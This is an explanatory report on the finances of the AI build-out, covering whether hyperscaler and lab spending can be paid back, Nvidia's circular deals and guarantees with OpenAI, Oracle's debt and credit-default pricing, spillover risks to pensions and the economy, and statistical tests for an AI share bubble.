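The $740 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 has to earn about $195 billion a year in cash for five years. At a 50 percent cash margin, customers would have to pay $390 billion a year. Anthropic's accounts suggest the margin is realistic. Of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spends 58 cents on computing. Running costs take only about 6 of those cents, which leaves about 52 to pay for equipment and buildings.

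The table assumes that the four companies keep spending $740 billion a year. The revenue needed then rises by $390 billion a year, to almost $2 trillion by the end of 2030, and levels off as the oldest equipment wears out. The labs' combined run rate starts at $130 billion at the end of 2026. The table shows the first year that ends with the run rate above the revenue needed. Because the data centers serve many other purposes, the last column assumes that the two labs have to cover only half of the spending.

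| Yearly growth in the labs' revenue | Labs pay for all of it | Labs pay for half |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2037 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2033 | 2031 |
| 75% | 2031 | 2030 |
| 100% | 2030 | 2029 |
| 150% | 2029 | 2028 |

The last column is more realistic, since Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power doesn't go to frontier labs. Even so, revenue would have to double every year for three years, to a run rate of over $1 trillion, to cover the cost in 2029. That is about a fifth of the $5 trillion that Appenzeller said the world spends on information technology each year. Owners would still have to make up for earlier shortfalls in revenue, and they would need additional revenue to cover equipment bought before 2026.

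Other assumptions make the table too pessimistic. It treats buildings and power lines as wearing out in five years. Using Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt data center, which include longer lifetimes for these assets, would reduce the revenue needed for each year's spending from $390 billion to about $285 billion. The $740 billion also includes some spending unrelated to AI.

When revenue catches up with cost depends more on whether companies keep building than on any of these details. If they stopped at the end of 2026, the revenue needed would stay at $390 billion, and labs that doubled their revenue every year could cover all of it during 2028. If spending keeps rising, revenue will take longer to catch up.

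The labs' revenue recently grew fast enough for the 100 percent row. It rose from $105 billion to $130 billion in a quarter, a pace that would more than double it in a year. But nearly all the growth since the start of October has come from Anthropic, whose growth is slowing too. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose 23 percent between July and October, whereas its booked revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter.

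### What the labs have promised to pay

A similar calculation based on the labs' own contracts needs fewer assumptions. Of the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, $447.5 billion is due before 2031. If computing keeps taking 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic needs about $770 billion of revenue in total by then. Starting from a run rate of $80 billion, its revenue would have to grow a little over 40 percent a year to reach that total.

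The next twelve months are harder because Anthropic needs about $120 billion of revenue to cover the $69.8 billion due by September 2027 at the same ratio. Revenue would have to grow about 24 percent each quarter, which is almost exactly its recent pace. If revenue falls short, Anthropic can draw on $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit, but computing would take a larger share of revenue and the company's losses would grow.

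Tully looked at seven of Anthropic's contracts, worth $630 billion in total, and found that the company could not cancel 70 percent of them by value. It might be able to avoid paying the remaining $189 billion.

OpenAI has promised to spend $750 billion by the end of 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). If all of that falls between 2027 and 2030, and computing takes 58 percent of revenue, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 113 percent a year, reaching a run rate of about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Even if OpenAI spent all its revenue on computing, it would need growth of about 75 percent a year. The two companies may define a commitment differently, but the difference between 40 and 113 percent is too large for definitions alone to explain.

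Anthropic has grown without buying much equipment. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, and its capital expenditure was $482 million. But Tully reports that the company now plans to buy chips for some data centers instead of renting them. It would then have to pay for the chips up front and bear the loss if they became obsolete early.

### How long the chips earn money

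The payback table assumes that chips earn a steady income for five years. If they last only three, the annual revenue needed to pay back one year's spending rises from $390 billion to $595 billion, but no date in the table moves by more than a year. Each year's equipment has to earn more, but fewer years' worth is in use at once, so the total revenue needed levels off at about $1.8 trillion a year instead of almost $2 trillion. But the owners would have to earn this from three years' worth of equipment instead of five, which would be much harder if customers pay by the amount of computing they use.

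Evidence from the rental market was mixed in late 2026. The high price of Anthropic's short-term computing shows that capacity was scarce in the third quarter, but The Information reported in early December that Nvidia was facing unsold servers and falling rental rates. Both can be true if supply caught up within a few months, or if the unsold servers weren't available in the places and amounts buyers wanted.

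A shortage of computing in one quarter is also poor evidence that a chip will still earn money in its fifth year. If suppliers charge a higher rate for computing now than under a contract lasting many years, they may expect the shortage to end. But part of the difference is a discount for certainty, since a supplier with a long contract doesn't have to find another customer.

A temporary shortage can still help owners a great deal if it comes early in a chip's life. To earn a 10 percent return over five years, an owner needs about $26 of cash a year for every $100 of equipment. If a shortage lets the owner collect $40 in each of the first two years, $15 a year is enough for the remaining three. The owner's cash income from the chip could therefore fall by more than 60 percent in the third year, and the investment would still return 10 percent. Owners who buy just before rents fall don't benefit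 in this way, because they miss the high early income.

That distinction may reconcile the two sides of the argument over depreciation. Nvidia's and CoreWeave's examples of old chips still in demand came from a period when computing was scarce, so chips bought in 2020 could have been a good investment even if those bought in 2026 are not.

### Whose money pays for the scarcity

In the third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27 billion and operating costs of about $41 billion, so customers covered about two-thirds of the costs. Investors covered most of the rest, and the remainder was expenses that didn't require cash, such as pay in shares.

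The two labs differ so much that their average is misleading. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so its customers were paying for its computing. OpenAI spent far more than it received, leaving a cash shortfall of $45 billion. If the investors' money that covered this shortfall all went on computing, it would pay the yearly cost of data centers that cost about $200 billion to build, by Epoch AI's figures. That is an upper limit, since OpenAI also pays staff and other bills, but it shows how investors' money can support a much larger amount of construction.

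There is good evidence that Anthropic's customers want what they buy. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much after a year to find out whether the models were useful. But in McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents who said AI added to their organization's profit had not grown in a year, so some of this spending may be a bet on future savings. Customers who are still experimenting can stop spending much more easily than Anthropic can cancel a data center.

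Some of Anthropic's revenue is insecure. Its five largest customers account for about a quarter of the total. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent came from customers who broke its rules, or roughly $2 billion in nine months. And it increasingly competes with companies that buy its models. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. Such a switch reduces Anthropic's revenue but makes little difference to chip owners, who can rent their chips to either lab.

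A fall in the labs' total spending is a bigger risk to chip owners. OpenAI was having trouble raising money in December, even after it cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. But a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI used up cash at the rate it expects for 2027, that would last about three years, less than the five years it would take to recover the cost of the new chips.

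## Debt, circular deals and who would bear the losses

The largest cloud companies will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Bank of England estimates in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In October 2025, Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs said that most of the big companies were paying for their investment with their own cash. A year later, much more of the money came from bond buyers, private lenders and landlords, and Nvidia had guaranteed part of OpenAI's future rent. If AI revenue falls short, some of the losses will fall on people who never chose to invest in AI.

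### Why borrowed money is more dangerous

If a company spends $100 of its own cash on a data center that turns out to be worth $70, its shareholders lose $30, and nothing else has to happen. If it puts in $20, borrows $80 and has no other assets, the shareholders lose their whole $20 and the lenders lose $10. Debt also has due dates. A company that owns its data center outright can wait three years for customers, while a borrower has to pay interest in the meantime and replace each loan that comes due. If lenders refuse to make new loans, the borrower may have to sell the data center when nobody is buying.

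The $305 billion of bonds is about 40 percent of the $740 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. The comparison is loose because the Bank of England also counts Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). Some companies also borrow by choice. Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, according to its filing for the quarter that ended in July (Nvidia, 2026). It could have done without the loan, since it had spent $39.8 billion buying back its own shares in six months, whereas Oracle is much less able to absorb the losses from a mistake.

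Bonds are the easiest borrowing to see. Companies also use three arrangements that are harder to track.

An off-balance-sheet vehicle is a separate company set up to own a data center. Investors put in some of the money, lenders supply the rest, and a cloud company rents the building. The vehicle owes the debt, so it doesn't appear on the cloud company's balance sheet. To reassure the lenders, the cloud company may promise that if it leaves early and the building is worth less than an agreed amount, it will pay the difference. In October 2025, Meta used such a vehicle to finance its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, which cost about $27 billion.

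A long lease usually doesn't go on the tenant's balance sheet until the building is ready to use. A company can therefore sign $100 billion of leases on unfinished data centers without immediately adding to its reported debt, though it has to disclose them in the notes to its accounts.

Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Much of the money comes from insurers and pension funds. These loans rarely trade, so the funds estimate their value, and a loan can be in trouble for some time before the estimate shows it. In 2026 Nvidia announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements.

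The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. Faisal points out that this total is not a loss. Most of it will do no harm if the companies earn enough to pay, but they will still be bound by the commitments if they don't.

### How $10 billion could go around in a circle

In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in it. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would pay in stages as each gigawatt was ready. If the payments were equal, each gigawatt would work roughly like this:

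1. A cloud company borrows money, buys a gigawatt of Nvidia systems and rents them to OpenAI. Nvidia books the full price as revenue.
2. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion and receives OpenAI shares.
3. OpenAI uses the $10 billion to pay rent. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year, so the money lasts about 14 months.
4. The cloud company uses the rent to pay its lenders.

In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees the customer that buys its products. Nvidia's planned deal with OpenAI is an example. Nvidia could have helped OpenAI just as much by charging $10 billion less for the chips, but then its revenue would have been $10 billion lower. Under the planned deal, it would report the full revenue and also own OpenAI shares. If the shares kept their value, Nvidia would have made both a sale and an investment. If they became worthless, it would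 in effect have given OpenAI a large discount without reporting lower sales.

That discount would be almost half if a gigawatt of servers costs $21 billion, as Epoch AI estimates. 李 reports in *英伟达掷15亿美元入股SB Energy ，锁定8GW AI算力，OpenAI将成为唯一租户* that Nvidia later forecast about $600 billion of revenue from 16 gigawatts for OpenAI. At that price per gigawatt, the discount would be a little over a quarter.

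#### What Nvidia did instead

The proposed $100 billion deal between Nvidia and OpenAI never happened. In December 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said "we still haven't completed a definitive agreement" (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026). Nvidia instead took a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

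In August 2026 Nvidia backed OpenAI with a guarantee instead of cash. SB Energy will build a data center campus in Ohio, and OpenAI has agreed to rent 4.25 gigawatts of it for 20 years. Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of this arrangement, less than half of the $250 billion in earlier press reports. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that if OpenAI defaults, SB Energy first has to look for another tenant at the same rent and then try to sell. Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall, up to the limit.

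Nvidia told investors that the guarantee covers only "defined portions of lease and power payments". It takes effect in nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first in the year from early 2028. The guarantee shrinks over the life of each lease and ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. In return, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively, and 李 reports that Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of them.

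The guarantee could be a good deal for Nvidia. Even with a one-in-four chance of having to pay the full $105 billion, the expected cost would be about $26 billion, much less than the revenue from one generation of chips. But OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is also when SB Energy would struggle to find another tenant and Nvidia's own sales would be falling. OpenAI has promised to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but it would be unlikely to have the money just after defaulting.

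### Inflated demand or ordinary sales finance

Critics of these deals say Nvidia is buying its own revenue. Defenders say suppliers have long helped customers pay, as carmakers do when they lend to car buyers, and that such financing doesn't mean the demand is fake. Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI also equals only about 7 percent of a year's data-center sales at the latest quarterly rate. Even if OpenAI spent all of that money on Nvidia's chips, it would explain little of Nvidia's growth.

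Nvidia also supports cloud companies that buy its systems by promising to rent $36 billion of computing power from them. A cloud company can rent that capacity to someone else for a better price, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. Nvidia therefore pays most when demand from other customers is weakest. These promises make cloud companies more willing to order chips before they know who will use them.

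Nvidia's customers also took longer to pay. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calculated that the average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the quarter to July, and that customers then owed Nvidia $63 billion. At 45 days, they would have owed about $47 billion, so Nvidia was in effect lending them about $16 billion more. Kress said the increase reflected longer terms for certain customers with good credit ratings, which is less worrying than slow payment by startups.

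The usual historical warning is Lucent, a telecom equipment maker. By 2000 it had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one startup, Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001. When such customers failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the future orders, and its shares eventually fell about 99 percent from their peak.

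Nvidia's guarantees and promises to rent computing add up to about $145 billion, or nearly 40 percent of its annual sales at the rate of the quarter that ended in July. That is a larger share than Lucent's, but the promises extend over many years, and Nvidia is far more profitable. It earned about $71 billion before tax in that quarter, so six months of profits at that rate would more than cover the Ohio guarantee. But its profits might be much smaller by the time anyone called on it to pay.

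Reports of the guarantee in July raised the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt from 0.40 to 0.82 percent of the amount insured, according to an investment manager quoted by The Next Web. By November, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Much of that is for parts and manufacturing, which Nvidia may have to pay for even if its customers stop ordering.

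Circular deals let companies build further ahead of the demand for AI than independent lenders would have allowed. The deals haven't created that demand, since people pay for ChatGPT and Claude.

### Oracle

Oracle, a software company that now also rents out AI computing power, depends more heavily on one customer. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) reports that Oracle has contracts for $664 billion of future revenue, about 45 percent of it from OpenAI. OpenAI's share is therefore roughly $300 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the contract would run for about five years from 2027, so OpenAI would pay an average of $60 billion a year. That is more than OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026, which was about $50 billion.

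Oracle has to spend money before it can deliver the computing power. Dubitsky puts its debt at $135 billion and its binding leases and equipment orders at another $300 billion. In December 2025 Oracle disclosed $248 billion of lease commitments, almost all for data centers. These leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, so if OpenAI doesn't renew its contract after five years, Oracle will need other customers for a decade or more.

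Dubitsky, a severe critic, wrote in 2025 that Oracle might be "patient zero" of an AI collapse. He calculates that its debt is 9.3 times its yearly earnings, while a company with a good credit rating should have about three times. Such ratios look worst midway through construction, because the company has borrowed for data centers that earn nothing yet. Oracle also has about $365 billion of contracts with customers other than OpenAI. If computing power stays scarce, it could rent OpenAI's share to someone else.

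#### What the bond market thinks

Investors can insure a bond with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that by October 2026 investors were buying this protection against defaults by Oracle and CoreWeave. *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* (BriefTea) reports that the price for Oracle reached a record 384.87 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on December 4. At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years costs about $385,000 a year.

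A rough formula turns the price into a chance of default:

*yearly chance of default = price of insurance / share of the debt lost in a default*

If lenders would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, the usual assumption, the price of insuring Oracle's debt implies a default chance of about 6.4 percent a year (3.85 / 0.60), or 27 percent over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance want a profit for taking the risk, and some buyers may be using Oracle as a convenient way to insure against trouble in AI debt generally.

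The record followed the reports that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent the same day, although nothing had happened to Oracle itself. The yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47 percent. Oracle would have to pay something similar on new bonds, or almost $850 million a year for every $10 billion borrowed, though it doesn't pay that rate on its existing debt.

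Higher interest alone would not ruin most of these projects. On equipment that lasts five years, a rise from 6 to 8.5 percent increases the yearly cost by about 7 percent, because most of the cost is the equipment itself. On a building that lasts 20 years, the same rise adds about 21 percent. Oracle's bigger problem would be losing access to lenders. In July, S&P Global cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above junk. Many insurers and bond funds have rules against holding junk bonds, so another cut could force some to sell Oracle's bonds and leave fewer buyers for new ones.

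Lenders to Oracle's projects have already lost money on paper. Dubitsky reports that an $18 billion loan for a data center in New Mexico was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar. That implies a loss of about $1.8 billion, though the borrower had not defaulted.

### Who would lose, and how it could spread

| Arrangement | Who loses if the AI customer stops paying |
|---|---|
| Hyperscaler pays from its own cash | Its shareholders |
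| Hyperscaler sells bonds | Its shareholders first, then bondholders if it defaults |
| Separate vehicle owns the data center | The hyperscaler, as far as its lease and guarantee go, then the vehicle's investors and lenders |
| OpenAI's lease in Ohio | Nvidia, up to $105 billion, then SB Energy and its lenders |
| OpenAI's contract with Oracle | Oracle's shareholders, then its bondholders and landlords |

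Pension funds and insurers appear in almost every row, because they own the shares, buy the bonds and supply much of the private credit. A pension fund that thinks it has diversified across technology shares, corporate bonds and property loans may depend on the same few companies for all three. The $305 billion of hyperscaler bonds is about 8 percent of what companies with good credit ratings will borrow in the bond market in 2026, so even a cautious bond fund will own some.

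Officials have become more worried about these links as borrowing has grown. In October 2025 the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom to the dot-com years but thought a bust was unlikely to cause a financial crisis, because companies were not paying for the investment with debt. That argument is much weaker now that they are borrowing more. Also in October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, warned that high asset prices left markets open to a disorderly fall. Market contacts surveyed by the US Federal Reserve for its November 2025 stability report named a turn in sentiment about AI as an important risk.

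The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026 contains the most detailed warning. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread to another. The committee was not predicting a crash, and the Bank found that a recent sharp fall in share prices had had limited effects on other markets.

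The Bank worries about a larger shock. Some hedge funds buy shares and government bonds with borrowed money. If their AI shares fall far enough, lenders demand repayment, and the funds sell whatever they can, including government bonds. Those sales could raise government borrowing costs. Morningstar reports that the Bank thinks AI companies may already be pushing up interest rates around the world by borrowing so much.

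A fall in construction could slow economic growth. If Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft halved their planned spending, they would cut $370 billion a year, or more than 1 percent of US GDP. Many of the chips come from abroad, so part of the cut would fall on Taiwan and other exporters. According to Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, Oracle's troubles matter beyond its own investors because the economy depends on this construction.

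Households would also spend less after losing money on shares. Gita Gopinath, a former senior IMF official, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a crash as bad as the dot-com one would wipe out $20 trillion of American household wealth and take about 2 percentage points off US growth. Most of that damage would come from falling share prices, regardless of who had paid for the data centers. Debt would add to it by bankrupting companies that might otherwise have recovered.

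### What a funding cut would do to AI progress

If investors stopped paying for data centers, the models might also improve more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated by how much. In their model, a lab uses computing power to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Both computing power and time horizons had grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which gives a simple rule:

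*future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)*

If computing power takes twice as long to double, so do time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same methods. Ten times the computing power went with almost three times the time horizon. The relationship was nearly a straight line on a logarithmic graph, though it flattened slightly for the largest models.

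They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecast from 2025, in which computing power keeps growing but more slowly from about 2028. Models would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

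Progress has since outpaced the seven-month doubling time they started from. If the proportional rule still held and computing power started growing half as fast, METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would rise to 7.2. Going from 27 hours to a month of work (about 167 hours) would then take about 19 months instead of nine and a half. That delay of about nine and a half months is much shorter than four years.

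The rule may also exaggerate the effect of a cut. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not labor, limits research. Under that assumption, AI systems that do more of the research can't make up for having fewer chips. But if METR is right that AI's labor explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, the speed-up suggests that labor matters too.

Chips that companies had already bought would still be usable after a crash, and new owners could rent them out for less, which would help any lab that still had money. Anthropic could keep operating on the revenue from its customers. If investors refused to cover OpenAI's cash shortfall, it would probably keep the computers that serve paying customers and cut the ones it uses for research.

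## What share prices and statistical tests show

Economists have used several methods to test share prices for signs of an AI bubble, and their results range from no bubble in the Nasdaq index as a whole to a 97 percent chance of one in AI shares. AI shares fell in February 2026, in the summer and again in November. Price movements alone don't prove there is a bubble, because prices can rise quickly for good reasons and fall for reasons that have little to do with AI.

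### Prices that grow faster than a random walk

A share price usually behaves roughly like a random walk, in which tomorrow's price is today's price plus a random step. A bubble should look different, because it has to keep growing, and the larger it gets, the more dollars it has to add each day. Explosive-price tests look for this pattern by fitting an equation to daily prices:

*tomorrow's price = constant + δ × today's price + random step*

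If δ is 1, the price follows a random walk. If δ is above 1, the price tends to rise faster the higher it gets. With a δ of 1.001 and no constant, a share at $100 gains 10 cents on an average day and a share at $200 gains 20 cents.

In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) applied such a test to six large technology companies and six chip and AI infrastructure companies. They re-estimated δ with each new day's price and noted when it rose too far above 1 to be likely due to chance. With 1,000 days of prices, that threshold is about 1.0007. To avoid counting short spikes, they required δ to stay above the threshold for two months.

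| Shares | Explosive episode |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, unfinished when the data ended |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, unfinished when the data ended |
| Micron | From October 2025, unfinished when the data ended |
| Broadcom, Palantir, ASML, Meta | Brief episodes |
| Microsoft, Apple, Amazon | None |
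| Nasdaq index, 2020–2026 | None |

A test from 2011 flagged explosive growth in 11 of the 12 shares between 2022 and 2026. The test assumes that random price changes stay about the same size, so a few weeks of wild trading can be misread as explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells allowed the size to change, and their overall test flagged six shares over the same years.

Even that result is less firm than it sounds. About one random walk in ten would cross the threshold Sarkar and Wells set, so one false alarm among 12 shares would be unsurprising. Six false alarms would be very unlikely if the shares moved independently, but chip shares tend to rise and fall together, which makes several at once more likely. By the stricter standard of a 95 percent confidence interval, only Micron's δ was clearly above 1.

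Passing the test doesn't rule out a bubble either. When Sarkar and Wells simulated bubbles that began halfway through the data, their test missed about a third of them. It can also record only one episode per share, so it would not have shown a second one at Nvidia in 2025. *Fearless versus Fearful Speculative Financial Bubbles* points out that standard tests can't detect bubbles that periodically collapse and restart.

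The test is also a poor guide to when to sell. Nvidia's episode ended in September 2024 without a lasting crash, and ten months later Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. In data from the 1990s, the test dates the start of the Nasdaq's bubble to April 1995. The index then rose for almost five years, and even at the bottom of the crash, in October 2002, it was higher than it had been in April 1995.

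### How often a steep rise ends in a crash

According to Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?*, Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance, challenged other economists in 2013 to predict the next one. Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School took up the challenge and published the results with Andrei Shleifer and Yang You in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019).

Greenwood, Shleifer and You found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices then crashed, falling by at least 40 percent within two years. The chance of a crash rose from about one in five after an industry had beaten the market by 50 points to about four in five after it had done so by 150 points.

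Fama was right, though, that average returns after these steep rises were not unusually low, because the industries that didn't crash often kept rising. If half of the industries fall 40 percent and the other half gain 50 percent, an investor who holds equal amounts of each still makes 5 percent.

Even in the cases that ended badly, investors who sold at the first alarm missed further gains, because prices rose another 30 percent on average before they peaked. A share that goes from $100 to $130 and then loses 40 percent ends at $78, so someone who sold at $100 was right but looked wrong for months. CEIBS's *AI Bubble* gives the example of Julian Robertson, a fund manager who correctly identified the dot-com bubble but closed his fund just before it burst.

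The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* finds that high valuations are fairly good at predicting low returns over ten years but useless for predicting returns over one. It also reports that the S&P 500 is more than 60 percent more expensive relative to sales than at the peak of the dot-com boom. This is partly because companies now keep more of each dollar of sales as profit, so the comparison is alarming mainly for people who expect profit margins to fall.

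Greenwood and his colleagues found some features that made a crash more likely, including unusual volatility, an accelerating price and companies issuing a lot of new shares. Share issuance helped change the mind of Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian. *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Lamont said "not yet" to a bubble in January but put the chance of one at 70 percent in November, in large part because the "smart money" was getting out of shares. Companies and early investors usually know more about a business than the people who buy from them, so heavy selling can mean that they think the price is high. The sign is ambiguous here because Anthropic also needed money for enormous computing bills.

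### 170 years of The Economist

In November 2026 many newspapers reported a 97 percent chance that AI shares were in a bubble. The figure comes from *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), which describes research at London Business School and the University of Cambridge.

The researchers used language models to read about 796,000 articles from The Economist. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, they scored the roughly 468,000 that substantively discussed financial markets for features such as the intensity of speculative stories. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) adds that the articles date from 1843 to 2013 and that the scores were compared with 22 bubbles in ten countries. The researchers then extended the index to September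 2026.

Three statistical models turned the scores into probabilities of a bubble. One of them, which looks for a common movement behind many noisy measures, gave 97 percent. It gave 92 percent for the peak of the dot-com bubble, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026). The other two models gave about 40 percent, which is high by historical standards. The Intellectualist (2026) points out in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* that none of the three models measures the chance of an imminent crash.

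Financial journalists warn of crashes far more often than crashes happen. On average, their coverage implied a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, but the true rate was 5.7 percent, according to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). Grotteria says crashes do sometimes follow the warnings, and the useful signal is whether journalists are warning more strongly than usual.

The index does contain some information. If one picks a bubble month and a normal month at random, the index is higher in the bubble month 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For the dot-com bubble, the figure is 94 percent. Wilkins presents the 94 percent as the index's probability of a bubble at the time, which seems to be a misreading. The index also reduces the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next year by 11 percent, so a typical error of 20 percentage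 points would fall to about 18.

Getting from there to 97 percent would take very strong evidence. Suppose one month in ten belongs to a bubble. The evidence would have to be nearly 300 times as likely in a bubble as in a normal month to raise the chance from 10 percent to 97 percent, but only six times as likely to raise it to 40 percent. An extreme reading can be much more informative than a typical one, but 22 bubbles in 170 years provide very few extreme readings to learn from. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey of definitions, argues that bubbles are hard to find with machine learning for the same reason, since rare events are hard to predict.

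Hindsight is also a risk, because a language model trained on the history of the 2000 crash may detect more warnings in a 1999 article than a reader would have at the time. The 40 percent estimates look more believable than the 97 percent estimate, and they still give investors good reason to worry.

### When a price is provably wrong

These methods all measure how prices or people behave, not fundamental value. A share that rose smoothly by about 19 percent a year for four years would cross Sarkar and Wells's threshold, even if the company's profits had grown just as fast. Micron makes a kind of memory that AI chips need and that was scarce in late 2025, and its share price may have exploded because its expected profits did.

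If the test used the ratio of price to profit instead, Nvidia would probably have shown no sign of a bubble in 2025, because its earnings had grown faster than its share price. But the dispute would then be about whether those earnings will last.

A share price can occasionally be proved wrong, but the best-known case shows that this takes special circumstances. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5 percent of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders. Each 3Com share would bring its owner about 1.5 Palm shares. Palm closed its first day at $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $143, but it closed at $82. Lamont and Richard Thaler did not need to forecast Palm's profits to show, in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003), that the two prices were inconsistent. Nobody has found an equally simple check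 for the price of Nvidia or Anthropic.

### What bonds did when new models came out

Share prices depend on which companies will profit from AI. Government bonds avoid that problem, because their yields depend on how fast investors expect the whole economy to grow. In the standard theory,

*real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth − ½ × γ² × variance of growth*

Here γ measures how much less people value an extra dollar as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or who think the world may end, have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. Long-term yields should therefore rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy or destroy it.

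*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected government bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. In the paper's economic model, the falls mean that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good and bad, had become less likely. For example, if the model's parameter γ is 1, a drop of 0.1 percentage points in yields corresponds to a drop of 0.1 points in expected yearly growth.

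This result counts against the view that investors already expected an economic transformation. But there were few major releases in those two years, and other news also moves bonds. Even a model that is a real advance can disappoint investors who had hoped for more. The theory also treats everyone as one average person. If AI raises expected growth but makes many workers fear for their jobs, those workers may save more, and yields could fall.

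### February 2026, when AI looked too good

That fear reached the stock market in February 2026. Software shares fell early in the month, after Anthropic released tools that let Claude do legal and other office work. Then Citrini Research, a small research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which describes an imagined future where AI works so well that companies replace highly paid office workers. In this scenario, the workers stop spending and default on their mortgages, and share prices collapse.

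Millions of people saw the report, and the S&P 500 fell on February 23. Investors sold shares in companies that AI might replace or undercut, such as IBM and the software firm Datadog. They bought shares in companies that sell things people need in any economy, such as the supermarket chain Kroger and the bleach maker Clorox. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days.

A profitable company can lose much of its value before it loses any customers if investors lower their expectations for its growth. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a software firm that will earn $1 per share next year is worth about $33 a share if investors expect 5 percent annual growth forever, but only $12.50 if they decide that AI will stop the growth.

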